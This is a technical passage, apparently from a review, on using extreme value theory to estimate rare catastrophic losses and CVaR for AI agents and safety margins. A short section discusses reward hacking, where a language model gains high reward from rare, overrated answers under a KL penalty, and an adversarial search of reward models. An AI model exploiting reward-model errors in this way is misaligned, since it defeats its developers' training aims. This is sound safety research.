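The same 1,000 episodes are compatible with all three rows. For the one-in-a-million loss, a safety margin based on the middle row would be too small by a factor of 15 if the bottom row is correct. More data narrows the range slowly, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of k. With 100,000 episodes and the same threshold, the team would have about 10,000 exceedances and an interval for ξ of about 0.47 to 0.53. The one-in-a-million loss could still be between about 500 and 840.

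A negative estimate of ξ implies a finite endpoint, but sampling error can leave that endpoint poorly determined. With 100 exceedances and ξ = −0.2, the standard error is 0.08. The 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to −0.04, which puts the endpoint about 3 to 25 scale units above the threshold. With 64 exceedances or fewer, the interval reaches zero, so an infinite endpoint is also consistent with the data.

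Even the way of computing an interval matters. Smith and Weissman reanalyse the yearly maximum flood heights at Hartford, Connecticut, from 1843 to 1934, to which the meteorologist Jenkinson had fitted a GEV distribution by hand. They estimate ξ at −0.26 with a standard error of 0.06, so the evidence for a finite endpoint looks strong, and they estimate that endpoint at 33.2 feet. The textbook interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is 28.1 to 38.3 feet. Its lower part is impossible, since the record includes a flood of 30 feet. A Bayesian analysis, which takes account of the lopsided uncertainty, gives 30.8 to 48.6 feet. An engineer who built for 38.3 feet would have taken far too much comfort from the symmetrical interval. (Both calculations also assume that the climate and the river stay the same. Cases in which real extremes passed a fitted bound are the subject of the next section.)

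### The Hill estimator

If the tail is known to be heavy, Hill's estimator (1975) is a simpler way to estimate ξ. It is the average of ln(loss/u) over the k losses above the threshold u, which is usually set to the next-largest loss. This is the maximum likelihood estimate if the tail is exactly c × x^(−1/ξ). Weissman's matching formula for a far quantile (1978) is u × s^ξ, with s as before.

Hill's estimator has a standard error of ξ/√k. With ξ = 0.5 and k = 100, that is 0.05 instead of 0.15. The error is smaller because the method makes a stronger assumption. It ties the scale to the threshold (σ = ξu) and cannot return a negative ξ.

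Hill's estimator also depends on where zero is set on the loss scale. Suppose the robot's exceedances follow the fitted GPD with ξ = 0.5. Hill's estimator with u = 12 would then average about 0.13, and Weissman's formula would put the one-in-a-million loss at about 53 instead of 642. If the team first subtracted 10 from every loss and from the threshold, the average would be exactly 0.5. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how heavy the tail is, but it changes Hill's estimate by a factor of about four. This is a problem for returns because designers often add a constant to the reward at each step, which shifts every return by the same amount when episodes have a fixed length.

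Smith (1987), in *Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions*, proposed an estimator based on GPD fits and showed that it often does better than Hill's. Belzile and Davison's comparison on real data supports this. They applied about 35 threshold-selection methods to 139 summers of daily rainfall in Padova, Italy. Their estimates of the daily rainfall expected to be exceeded once a century ranged from 108 to 125 mm with GPD fits, and from 48 to 348 mm with Hill's estimator and related ones. The 48 mm estimate is plainly wrong, because daily rainfall exceeded that level about 45 times in the 139 summers.

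### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold gives many exceedances and a small standard error, but includes routine losses that may follow a different pattern, which biases the fit. A high threshold has the opposite problem. For Hill's estimator, the expected squared error is approximately

ξ²/k + (bias)²

where the bias grows with the gap between the local shape at the threshold and its limiting value. Raising k shrinks the variance and usually increases the bias. In theory the best k can be worked out from how fast the tail approaches its limit, but Belzile and Davison report that estimates of this speed are far too noisy to be useful.

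The traditional way to choose the threshold u is to look at plots. Above a good threshold, the estimates of ξ should stay level as u rises, and the average excess over u should follow a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). That slope is −½ for the uniform, 0 for the exponential and 1 for the Pareto. But experts often disagree about the same plot, and asking one is too slow when a training program needs a new threshold after every update.

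Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, automate the choice of the threshold u. Their procedure fits a GPD above each of a list of thresholds, ordered from low to high. It then checks each fit with the Anderson–Darling test, which measures the distance between the fitted and observed distributions and gives extra weight to the tails. Each test gives a p-value, which is small when the GPD fits badly. A rule called ForwardStop averages −ln(1 − p) over the first threshold, the first two, the first three and so on, and finds the longest run whose average is at most a chosen level. It rejects every threshold in that run, and the next one up becomes u.

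For example, suppose the p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.60, and the chosen level is 0.1. The running averages of −ln(1 − p) are 0.010, 0.015, 0.129 and 0.326. The procedure rejects the two lowest thresholds and uses the third.

Bader and colleagues tested this on simulated samples in which only the upper half of 1,000 observations followed a GPD. The procedure should have rejected about 33 of the 50 candidate thresholds, and it rejected a median of 33. Stopping at the first threshold that passed the test gave a median of 29, so it tended to leave data that didn't follow a GPD in the fit. On winter rainfall data from the western United States, ForwardStop rejected every threshold at 348 of 720 weather stations. Bader and colleagues regard this as a useful safeguard, because a fixed rule such as "use the top 10%" would have fitted a GPD at those stations anyway.

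ForwardStop's mathematical guarantee assumes independent p-values, but the p-values here come from overlapping data. Belzile and Davison therefore call the rule invalid in this setting, although they grant that the resulting error seems small in simulations.

The test also misses some differences that matter, which is a more serious weakness for safety work. Bader and colleagues measured how often it rejects, at the 5% level, samples that do not follow a single GPD. For samples from a lognormal distribution, the rate was 28% with 100 observations and 98% with 400. But for an equal mixture of two GPDs, one with ξ = 0 and the other with ξ = 0.4, it was 10% with 100 observations and 11% with 400. Beyond a high enough threshold, nearly all the losses in such a mixture come from the component with ξ = 0.4, so a designer could fit a single GPD, pass the test and extrapolate with too small a ξ.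 Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that failing to reject the GPD doesn't show that the excesses follow it.

No threshold-selection method is best in every case. In Belzile and Davison's simulations, where the target was the 0.999 quantile, many automatic procedures returned the lowest threshold available. The simulations also included an "oracle" benchmark, which used the true quantile to find the threshold whose estimate came closest to it. That threshold was usually between the 0.87 and 0.9 quantiles. For the robot, this would mean 100 to 130 exceedances, so the team's choice of 100 is reasonable. Still, most tails change gradually and have no "correct" threshold, so it is sensible to repeat the calculation at several thresholds and see how much the final number changes. For a safety margin, the far quantile matters more than ξ, and the two don't always move together, because changes in σ can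 offset changes in ξ.

### What the fit adds and what it assumes

The fit uses losses that are bad but not disastrous, so the robot's estimated CVaR at level 0.999 rests on 100 episodes instead of one. Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, tested whether this helps. They drew up to 5,000 losses from known distributions (GPD, lognormal and Weibull), updated the fitted estimate and the simple average of CVaR at level 0.999 after each draw, and repeated this 1,000 times. In most settings the fitted estimate was worse at first and better later. It was already closer to the true value in most runs while its root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was still higher than the simple average's, because it sometimes missed by a lot.

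The likely cause is the 1 − ξ in the denominator of the CVaR formula. As the estimate of ξ approaches 1, the CVaR estimate grows without bound. Troop and colleagues therefore kept the estimate of ξ below 1 and discarded any threshold at which it exceeded 0.9. This stabilizes the CVaR estimates, but it also produces a finite CVaR when the true one is infinite. A safety team should at least log how often the cap takes effect.

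To get the extra precision, the designer has to assume that the losses are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that the threshold is high enough for the GPD to hold, and that the GPD continues to hold up to the level of interest. The log can provide some evidence for the first two assumptions but almost none for the third, and the impossibility results in the previous section still apply.

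Suppose the robot also has a one-in-10,000 chance per episode of a collision with a loss of 5,000 units. Like the ticket seller's payouts, collisions are missing from about 90% of logs, and in those logs the exceedances, plots and tests all look the same as before. The fitted one-in-a-million loss is still 642, but the true one is at least 5,000. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because no loss in the log comes from a collision. The limit theorems still hold, but they describe what happens as the threshold approaches the endpoint, and a threshold of 12 is far below the part of the tail where collisions dominate.

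The designer therefore has to list separately the kinds of failure that could occur but have not yet occurred. The rule of three still gives an upper bound on how often each could happen, but the size of the loss has to be estimated from engineering knowledge.

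## Heavy tails and upper bounds that were exceeded

The largest loss observed keeps growing as an agent runs, even if neither the agent nor its environment changes. If losses have a heavy tail, the largest loss in a million episodes can be dozens of times the largest in the first thousand. If losses are bounded, estimates of the upper bound from short records are often too low.

### How fast the maximum grows

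Let m be the median of the sample maximum, so that the largest of n losses exceeds m half the time. The probability that all n losses stay at or below m is then ½. For large n, this means that

P(loss > m) ≈ 0.693/n

where 0.693 is ln 2. Solving for m gives about 1 − 0.69/n for the uniform distribution, ln n + 0.37 for the exponential and 1.2√n for the Pareto.

| Number of losses | Uniform on 0 to 1 | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, 1/x² |
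|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 7.3 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 0.99993 | 9.6 | 120 |
| 100,000 | 0.999993 | 11.9 | 380 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999993 | 14.2 | 1,200 |

For any heavy tail with shape parameter ξ, a thousandfold increase in sample size multiplies the maximum by about 1,000^ξ once the sample is large enough. This factor is about 4 for ξ = 0.2, 32 for ξ = 0.5 and 250 for ξ = 0.8, and the robot team's 100 exceedances were compatible with all three values of ξ.

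The maximum also varies much more from log to log when the tail is heavy. In 95% of logs of 1,000 losses, it lies between 5.6 and 10.6 for the exponential, but between 16 and 199 for the Pareto. Two teams that test the same Pareto-tailed agent could report worst losses that differ by a factor of five.

### Percentage margins

Software engineers run into this problem when a program has to finish before a deadline. Developers of software that controls a car's brakes, for example, need to know its worst-case execution time. Calculating this from the code and the processor design is often impractical. A common alternative is to time many runs, take the longest and add a margin, such as 20%.

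Suppose a program takes 100 microseconds plus a random delay and runs 100 times a second. The team times 1,000 runs. If the delay is exponential with a mean of 1 microsecond, the longest run typically takes 107 microseconds, and the 20% margin raises the limit to 129. The program will exceed that limit about once in 950 years. If the delay follows the Pareto distribution, the longest run typically takes 138 microseconds and the limit is 166. The program will exceed that limit about every 43 seconds.

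In the exponential case, the margin adds 21 microseconds to the allowed delay, and each one divides the probability of an overrun by 2.7. In the Pareto case, the margin raises the allowed delay from 38 to 66 microseconds, but the probability of an overrun is inversely proportional to the square of the delay, so it falls only to a third of its earlier value.

Even the exponential case is safe only because the constant part of the running time is large. If the program took 1 microsecond plus the same exponential delay, a 20% margin would add less than 2 microseconds, and overruns would occur about every 75 seconds. A percentage margin on an agent's losses has the same weakness, because adding a constant to every reward changes the size of the margin but not the risk.

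The robot's largest recorded loss is 30 units, and doubling it gives a limit of 60. Under the exponential model from the first section, about one of the next million episodes would exceed that limit, compared with about 160 under the GPD that the team fitted, with ξ = 0.5. A sensible margin therefore depends on ξ and the number of episodes planned, so no single percentage works for every system.

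### Bounded losses that look unbounded

A program that always finishes has a longest possible running time, even if its measured delays look Pareto-distributed. Many losses are also bounded. A robot can destroy only what is within its reach, and a pandemic can kill at most everyone alive. But if the bound is far above every logged value, the data can look the same as data from an unbounded tail.

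This causes trouble when the fitted ξ is 1 or more, since a bounded loss can't have the infinite mean that such a GPD implies. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to use the fitted tail without ignoring the bound. Let H be the largest possible loss and u the threshold. They transform each loss Y above u into

Z = u − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − u))

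This barely changes losses far below H, but it moves H itself to infinity. With u = 12 and H = 10,000, a loss of 30 becomes 30.04 and a loss of 9,000 becomes about 23,000. The transformed losses have no upper bound, so a GPD with positive ξ is a legitimate model for them. Taleb and Cirillo fit one, then reverse the transformation to find the mean of the original losses. They call the result the shadow mean because it isn't directly visible in the data. With a = 1/ξ and x = aσ/H, the mean loss above u is

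u + (H − u) × eˣ × xᵃ × Γ(1 − a, x)

where Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, which standard software can compute.

If the robot's team had found ξ = 1.25 and σ = 1 above the threshold of 12, the fitted GPD would have an infinite CVaR. If everything in the robot's reach were worth 10,000 units, the shadow mean would be about 32. This is the CVaR at level 0.9, since one episode in ten passes the threshold. With a bound of a million units, it would be about 69. A hundredfold increase in the bound only roughly doubles the CVaR, so even a rough value for the bound is useful.

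The shape of the tail near H matters less in this example. Cutting off the GPD at 10,000 and rescaling the rest gives a mean of about 29 instead of 32. Counting every larger loss as exactly 10,000 gives a mean of about 34.

The shadow mean is often well above the sample mean, because the recorded losses usually include none of the largest possible events. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies the method to war casualties, with the world's population as the upper bound. For the lower casualty thresholds, the shadow mean is almost three times the sample mean. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the method to pandemics, whose death tolls also look like draws from a distribution with an infinite mean.

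For a safety team, this is better than forcing ξ below 1, as Troop and colleagues did to stabilize their CVaR estimates, because the answer then depends on a bound the team can defend instead of an arbitrary cap on ξ. It is still an extrapolation, since the robot's log stops at 30 and the answer depends on the same tail continuing almost all the way to 10,000.

### The heatwave that exceeded its fitted bound

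In the previous examples, the data suggested no bound where one existed. A fitted bound can also be too low, as happened with temperatures in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada, where a heatwave in June 2021 killed hundreds of people.

Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, analysed the temperature on the hottest day of each year, averaged over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. They fitted a GEV distribution whose centre rises with the global mean temperature. The fit described the data up to 2020 very well, and its shape parameter of about −0.4 implied an upper bound of 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. The previous record was 34.0 °C, and in 2021 the temperature reached 39.7 °C.

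The heatwave exceeded the estimated bound by more than six standard errors. According to the fitted model, it could not happen. Philip and colleagues tried two other ways of fitting the distribution, with very different results:

| Use of the 2021 heatwave | Shape parameter ξ | How often such heat should occur |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | about −0.4 | never |
| Leave it out, but require a bound above 39.7 °C | about −0.2 | at most once in 10,000 years |
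| Include it in the data | −0.5 to 0 | about once in 1,000 years, and at most once in 100 |

Philip and colleagues found none of the three fully satisfactory. The second fits the earlier years noticeably worse. The third treats the heatwave as a draw from the same distribution as earlier ones, which may be wrong. They considered that the region may have been very unlucky, or that processes such as feedback from dry soil may have amplified the heat beyond anything in the record. In the latter case, the old data came from a different distribution, and fitting them more carefully would not have helped much.

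Bad luck is a more plausible explanation than it sounds, because people only started asking about this region after the heatwave. The affected area was about 1.5% of the world's land, so there are about 60 regions of that size. If each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of such a heatwave each year, one will occur somewhere about every 15 years. A company that monitors 60 independent kinds of loss should likewise expect a "once in 1,000 years" loss about every 15 years.

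### Why short records give low bounds

Even without a new mechanism, short records tend to give bounds that are too low. For example, if a designer knows that losses are uniform from zero up to an unknown endpoint, the maximum likelihood estimate of the endpoint is the sample maximum, which is always below the true endpoint.

Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, measured this bias for GEV fits. They simulated an ocean-covered planet, combined data from different locations into a record of almost 13,000 years, and compared fits to short pieces of it with a fit to the whole. When the true ξ was negative, the short pieces gave a ξ that was too low, so the tail appeared to end too soon. When the true ξ was positive, the short pieces tended to make the tail look slightly too heavy.

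Reducing the bias took about 30 to 50 years of data, depending on the variable and the latitude. Even then, an estimate from a single 30- or 50-year record could easily be off by 20% for the rainfall expected once in 100 or 1,000 years. The median of many ten-year estimates was more stable but still too low. A team with many short logs from the same policy is therefore better off combining the losses first and fitting the tail once.

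Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023), in *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records*, ran a similar test with 71-year periods from more realistic climate simulations. Their paper *The Effect of a Short Observational Record on the Statistics of Temperature Extremes* (2023) concludes that the standard method generally underestimates extreme temperatures and makes rare heatwaves look rarer than they are. Climate change has made the bias worse. The estimates are still biased when they include the heatwave that prompted the analysis.

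Using data from similar places helps more. In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) fitted models to data up to 2020 from 438 weather stations in the US part of the region. When they fitted each station separately and allowed for greenhouse gases, the 2021 heat exceeded the estimated bound at over 38% of stations. Adding drought, El Niño and urban growth reduced this to 28%. Pooling climate information across nearby stations reduced it to 10.3%, and also modelling how a single heatwave affects many stations at once reduced it to 3.4%. Where the bound was still exceeded, its uncertainty interval included the 2021 temperature.

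This is good evidence for pooling, though Zhang and colleagues designed their model after the heatwave and knew what it had to explain. Risser, Zhang and Wehner (2025) ran a broader test on 7,992 stations worldwide in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*. They withheld 1,545 exceptionally high temperatures from the fits and checked whether each was below its estimated bound. They report that better use of nearby stations could explain about 70% of the temperatures that were "impossible" under standard methods.

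Withholding the extremes was essential because a fitted bound is always above the largest value used in the fit, so it can't fail a test on its own data. Risser and colleagues also discarded 147 candidate extremes, about 9% of the total, as measurement errors. A safety team should also check its largest losses for logging errors, but it should choose the procedure in advance because otherwise it may discard the losses it most needs to see.

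Another remedy is to remove the model's hard bound. *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) does this for GEV distributions with negative ξ, so that new records no longer have zero probability. This is a sensible precaution, but the probability of going far above the old bound then depends on the replacement tail, and the log has little information about that tail.

### CLEVER and the robustness of neural networks

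A fitted bound can be badly wrong even in software, where a designer can take as many samples as the computing budget allows. Temperature records, by contrast, grow only as new observations arrive.

A change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image. Designers want to know the size of the smallest change that can do this. Attacks on the network give only an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a score called CLEVER, which uses extreme value theory to estimate a lower limit.

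Let g be the network's score for the correct class minus its score for a wrong class. The network keeps its answer as long as g stays positive. If the gradient of g is never larger than L near the image, a change of size d can reduce g by at most L × d, so any change smaller than

g/L

is harmless, provided it stays within the region to which L applies. The difficulty is finding L. CLEVER samples random points near the image, computes the size of the gradient at each, fits a GEV distribution with negative ξ to the largest values, and uses its endpoint as L.

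An endpoint estimate that is too low makes the network look safer than it is. If g = 2 and the estimate of L is 10, the score is 0.2. But if the true L is 40, a change of just over 0.05 might be enough to cause an error.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds each input value before it reaches the network, so the output changes in steps instead of along a smooth slope. The gradient on each step is zero, and random points almost never land exactly on an edge. CLEVER therefore measures a zero gradient at the points it samples and rates the network as extremely robust, although a small change can still push an input over an edge and change the answer.

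CLEVER's theory excludes functions with sudden jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a very steep ramp, which keeps every gradient finite. But he could make the ramps so narrow that a sample of any given size would almost certainly miss them, just as it can miss a rare, large loss. He added that rounding on an ordinary computer can have similar effects, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

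Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network works. A designer who knows about the rounding step can ignore it when computing gradients, because rounding changes the input only slightly. They tested this with 100 images on a large image classifier. Without rounding, the average score for a randomly chosen wrong class was 0.36. Coarser colours reduced it to 0.26 and JPEG compression to 0.28, so neither made the network look falsely robust. The smallest successful attacks had an average size of 0.53, above all three scores.

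Weng and colleagues concluded that their results "remedy the concerns", but this is only partly true. Goodfellow had already granted that CLEVER may give reasonable estimates if the user knows what is hiding the gradients and can remove it. Weng and colleagues showed that this works for two known causes. But users can't remove a cause nobody has noticed, and passing a comparison with known attacks doesn't rule out a better attack. CLEVER may be useful for comparing designs, but a safety margin based on it needs another source of assurance.

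### How heavy are the tails of rewards?

The dangerous extreme so far has been a large loss, but a very large reward can also be dangerous when the reward is an imperfect estimate. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. To stop the language model from exploiting errors in these predictions, they penalize it for moving too far from its original behaviour. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

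Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. They call a tail heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential. This definition is broader than requiring positive ξ and includes, for example, the lognormal distribution.

As an example of this failure, suppose the original model's rewards follow a Pareto distribution with a mean of 2, where one answer in 100 million gets a reward above 10,000. If the model changes so that one answer in 1,000 does, the mean reward rises to about 22, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01, because 99.9% of answers are as before. If rewards were exponential with a mean of 1, raising the mean by the same 20 units would require a KL divergence of at least 17. With a heavy tail, a model can therefore get a very high average reward from rare, vastly overrated answers while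 staying close to its original behaviour, even if its answers are no better than before.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of two open reward models. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that language models process), and the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Rewards from the smaller model were approximately normal, as were Starling's for the Llama text. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random text were heavy-tailed. One outlier suggested they might be, and Hill's estimator gave about 0.20 for the highest values, but that estimate is weak evidence either way because Hill's estimator can't be negative and depends on where the reward scale has its zero.

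Random sampling can miss rare, extreme rewards, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for them with a method for attacking language models. The best sequence they found was so improbable under Llama that using it for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of about 13, but this would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They concluded that the reward models' tails appeared light.

This is only partly reassuring. By the rule of three, a sample of 16,000 can easily miss any kind of text with a probability below about one in 5,000, and training optimizes for text that scores well. The search was far from exhaustive, and both reward models are small by the standards of 2026. Light tails are also not enough, because Kwa and colleagues' positive result requires errors to be independent of an answer's true quality, which seems to be false in practice. Earlier experiments had already found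 that too much optimization made answers worse, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined had light tails.

A bounded reward prevents this failure but can cause another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Its true profits are heavy-tailed, so if its designers clip the rewards to a fixed range, the agent has no reason to avoid a loss far beyond that range.

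### What the theory of heavy-tailed losses assumes

Some reinforcement learning algorithms come with guarantees for heavy-tailed losses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes*, present algorithms for environments with a fixed number of states and actions. They allow the loss at each step to be unbounded, but require

mean of |loss|ᵖ ≤ cᵖ

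for some p above 1 and at most 2. A GPD tail can meet this condition only if ξ is below 1/p. With p = 2 the variance must be finite, which excludes the Pareto example. A smaller p admits heavier tails, but ξ must always be below 1.

Heavier tails make learning slower. When losses can change arbitrarily from episode to episode, the guaranteed upper bound on total regret over T episodes grows like T^(1/p), apart from factors that depend on the environment. A smaller p means heavier tails. Over a million episodes, T^(1/p) is 1,000 for p = 2 and 10,000 for p = 1.5.

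The algorithms also need p and c as inputs. Chen and colleagues cite methods that don't need them, but only for simpler problems in which actions don't affect future states. We can't confirm a value of c from a log without further assumptions, because a loss too rare to appear in the log can make the mean on the left-hand side arbitrarily large.

Even with the right inputs, the guarantee covers only average losses. The algorithm skips losses above a threshold so that a few huge values don't distort its estimates, and it corrects for the bias that skipping causes. This is reasonable for finding the policy with the lowest expected loss, but a designer who needs a safety margin has to keep a separate record of the skipped losses, since they contain most of the information about the tail.

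## Estimating tail losses while a policy is trained

An agent that learns to avoid disasters needs a new estimate of its tail losses at every update, often from only a few thousand episodes. The usual estimate is the average of the worst losses in the latest batch. Several newer methods fit a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to the batch instead.

### The empirical estimate and its error

The empirical estimate of CVaR at level α from losses X₁, …, Xₙ is

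q̂ + 1/(n(1 − α)) × the sum of max(Xᵢ − q̂, 0)

where q̂ is the empirical quantile. When n(1 − α) is a whole number, this is the mean of the n(1 − α) largest losses, which for 1,000 losses and α = 0.999 is the sample maximum. (Some papers average every loss at or above q̂. This adds one more loss, so here it would give the mean of the two largest, which is lower.)

If the losses follow the Pareto distribution, the true CVaR at this level is about 63. The largest of 1,000 losses stays below x with a probability of about e^(−1,000/x²), which is 78% for x = 63. Most samples therefore make the policy look safer than it is, and half give an estimate of 38 or less. The average estimate is only 56, even though a few very large maxima raise it.

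For large samples, the standard error of the empirical estimate is about

√((v + αd²)/(n(1 − α)))

where v is the variance of the losses beyond the quantile and d is the CVaR minus the quantile. For the exponential distribution both are 1, so at level 0.99 a thousand losses give a standard error of 0.45 on a CVaR of 5.6. For the Pareto distribution v is infinite and the formula is useless. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, point out that the usual confidence intervals for the empirical CVaR require a finite variance, which rules out many heavy tails.

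During training, these errors can make a worse policy look better. Suppose every loss under policy B is 20% larger than under policy A, and both have Pareto tails. If the team runs 1,000 separate episodes of each and compares the empirical CVaRs at level 0.999, it picks B about 41% of the time. If it instead fits a GPD to the top 100 losses of each by maximum likelihood, the standard errors from the section on tail fitting imply that it would still pick B about 42% of the time.

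A team with a simulator can sometimes reduce these errors by deliberately generating more bad episodes and correcting for their extra frequency, but it needs to know which conditions cause bad episodes.

### Choosing among fixed options

The bandit is the simplest learning problem with a tail objective. An agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and each arm has its own fixed loss distribution. For each arm, Troop and colleagues fit a GPD to the losses seen so far and estimate its CVaR at level 0.999. The agent then usually picks the arm with the lowest estimate.

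The study with the single-arm tests described earlier also included tests with five arms, using GPD, lognormal and Weibull losses in turn. The agent picked arms at random for the first 1,000 rounds, then explored in 10% of rounds until round 5,000. In the GPD test, ξ ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, so the true CVaRs ranged from about 64 for the safest arm to about 1,570 for the riskiest. The sample average found the safest arm more often at first, but the fitted estimate did so later. Because the true tails were known, this is good evidence that fitting the tail can improve decisions, but only after a period in which it makes them worse.

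In *Best-Arm Identification Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2022), the same researchers used the fit in a different algorithm, which has a fixed budget of draws and drops the arm with the highest estimated CVaR after each phase. They report a significant improvement over using the sample average when the arms are heavy-tailed.

If the cap on ξ rules out every threshold, this version falls back on the sample average. This is risky because, according to the paper, the lack of an allowed threshold suggests an infinite CVaR. The arm still gets a finite estimate, usually a low one, so it could rank ahead of a safer arm. A safety team would do better to reject an arm with no allowed threshold.

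*Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) shows more generally that bandit algorithms with a built-in value for a parameter of the loss distributions can learn inconsistently if that value is wrong. Troop and colleagues estimate ξ from the data, but their method still assumes that ξ is below 1.

Troop and colleagues (2021) correct both the CVaR formula and the estimates of ξ and σ for the fact that the excesses only approximately follow a GPD. The corrected estimator is unbiased in the limit of large samples and comes with a confidence interval. It also works with a much lower threshold, so it can use more of the data. But the corrections depend on how fast the tail approaches its limiting shape, which, as noted earlier, is very hard to estimate.

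### Training a policy on the fitted CVaR

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, move from fixed options to a policy with adjustable parameters. At each update their algorithm does the following:

1. It runs n episodes under the current policy, fits a GPD to the largest total costs and computes the CVaR.
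2. It changes one parameter slightly, runs n more episodes and computes the CVaR again with the same threshold.
3. It repeats the second step for every other parameter.
4. It moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the CVaR.

Davar and colleagues use the same random seed for the original and the changed policies, so both get the same random draws. If policies A and B above had shared their draws, every loss under B would have been 20% larger than the matching loss under A, and even the empirical estimate would have ranked them correctly every time.

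Their first test drew costs from a GPD with ξ = 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, so the true tail was known. The policy was a single number θ that set the scale to (θ − 0.4)² + 2, which made 0.4 the best θ. Each update used 2,000 costs and a CVaR level of 0.998, so the sample average used about four costs. Over 50 runs, the fitted version approached the best θ faster in all three cases, and its advantage grew with ξ.

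This is an easy test for a tail method. The GPD is exact above every threshold, and θ multiplies all costs by the same factor, so minimizing the mean or median would give the same policy. In a realistic safety problem, the policy with the lowest average loss may have the worst tail, as with the ticket seller in the first section.

The second test did involve a trade-off. A bank has sold a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price in 26 weeks. The bank can protect itself against large price moves by buying other options, but these are expensive, so it must decide what fraction of this risk to remove. Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of several fractions and found that removing about 60% of the risk gave the lowest CVaR at level 0.999, about 40. They then ran both algorithms 100 times with either 1,000 or 10,000 paths per update.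 The fitted version had clearly smaller errors in both the policy and the CVaR, especially with 1,000 paths. Neither version settled on the best policy, which Davar and colleagues attribute to the bias of both estimators in finite samples.

The hedging result is more convincing than the first test because the losses did not have to follow a GPD. But the tail was not very heavy. In the simulated market, the logarithm of the share price has an exponential tail, and with the paper's parameters this gives the price a ξ of only about 0.02.

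Estimating the gradient by changing one parameter at a time is too slow for a neural network. In October 2026, Pérez Mendoza and Godin computed the whole gradient at once instead. They hold the threshold fixed, use the moment formulas to estimate ξ and σ from the excesses, and then calculate the CVaR from ξ and σ. Every step is differentiable, so standard software can calculate how each network parameter affects the CVaR. Their network has about 9,900 parameters, so the earlier method would have needed about 9,900 extra batches per update.

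They first repeated the test with a known tail, using ξ = 0.4, two parameters and a CVaR level of 0.99. Starting from (4, −3), the fitted version reached (1.99, −0.99) after 100 iterations, and the optimum was (2, −1). The empirical version took a similar path. This shows that the gradient works, but not that the fit adds anything. (Here too, the policy only changed the scale of the losses.)

The main test was again hedging a call option. The share started at 100, the option's strike price was 140, and the network adjusted its holding daily for 63 days. The share price occasionally jumped, usually upwards. Both versions minimized CVaR at level 0.999 with the same network and training paths. In four runs of each, the fitted version improved faster during the first 15 or so passes through the data and varied less between runs. After about 20 passes, both versions had similar average CVaR on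 validation data.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin then evaluated trained policies on 100,000 ordinary paths and on 3,000 extreme ones. They defined a path as extreme if the option's payoff was in the top 0.1%.

| Hedging loss | Ordinary paths, empirical | Ordinary paths, fitted | Extreme paths, empirical | Extreme paths, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
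| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted version did much better on the extreme paths, but these are the paths with the largest payoffs, not necessarily those with the largest hedging losses. A policy could do better on them and worse on other dangerous paths, and the similar CVaRs on validation data don't rule this out. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk.

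The two samples are also hard to reconcile. About 100 of the 100,000 ordinary paths should be extreme, and about five of those should produce a loss above 49 for the empirical policy. But its largest loss on the ordinary paths was 50.09, and a maximum this low has only about a 1% chance if the extreme sample is representative. Either the ordinary sample contained unusually few large losses by chance, or the two evaluations differed in some way.

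The fitted version kept its advantage on extreme paths when the comparison was repeated with 50,000 to 400,000 training paths. If the fit helped only by making up for scarce data, its advantage should have shrunk, because at level 0.999 the empirical estimate uses 50 losses in the smallest case and 400 in the largest. The fit may also help by changing what the agent optimizes, since the fitted CVaR depends on the mean and variance of all losses above the threshold.

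The market in this test has no heavy tail either, although the paper calls the extreme sample the "heavy-tail regime". Every moment of the share price is finite, so the option's payoff has a limiting ξ of zero.

### Fitting a tail inside the critic

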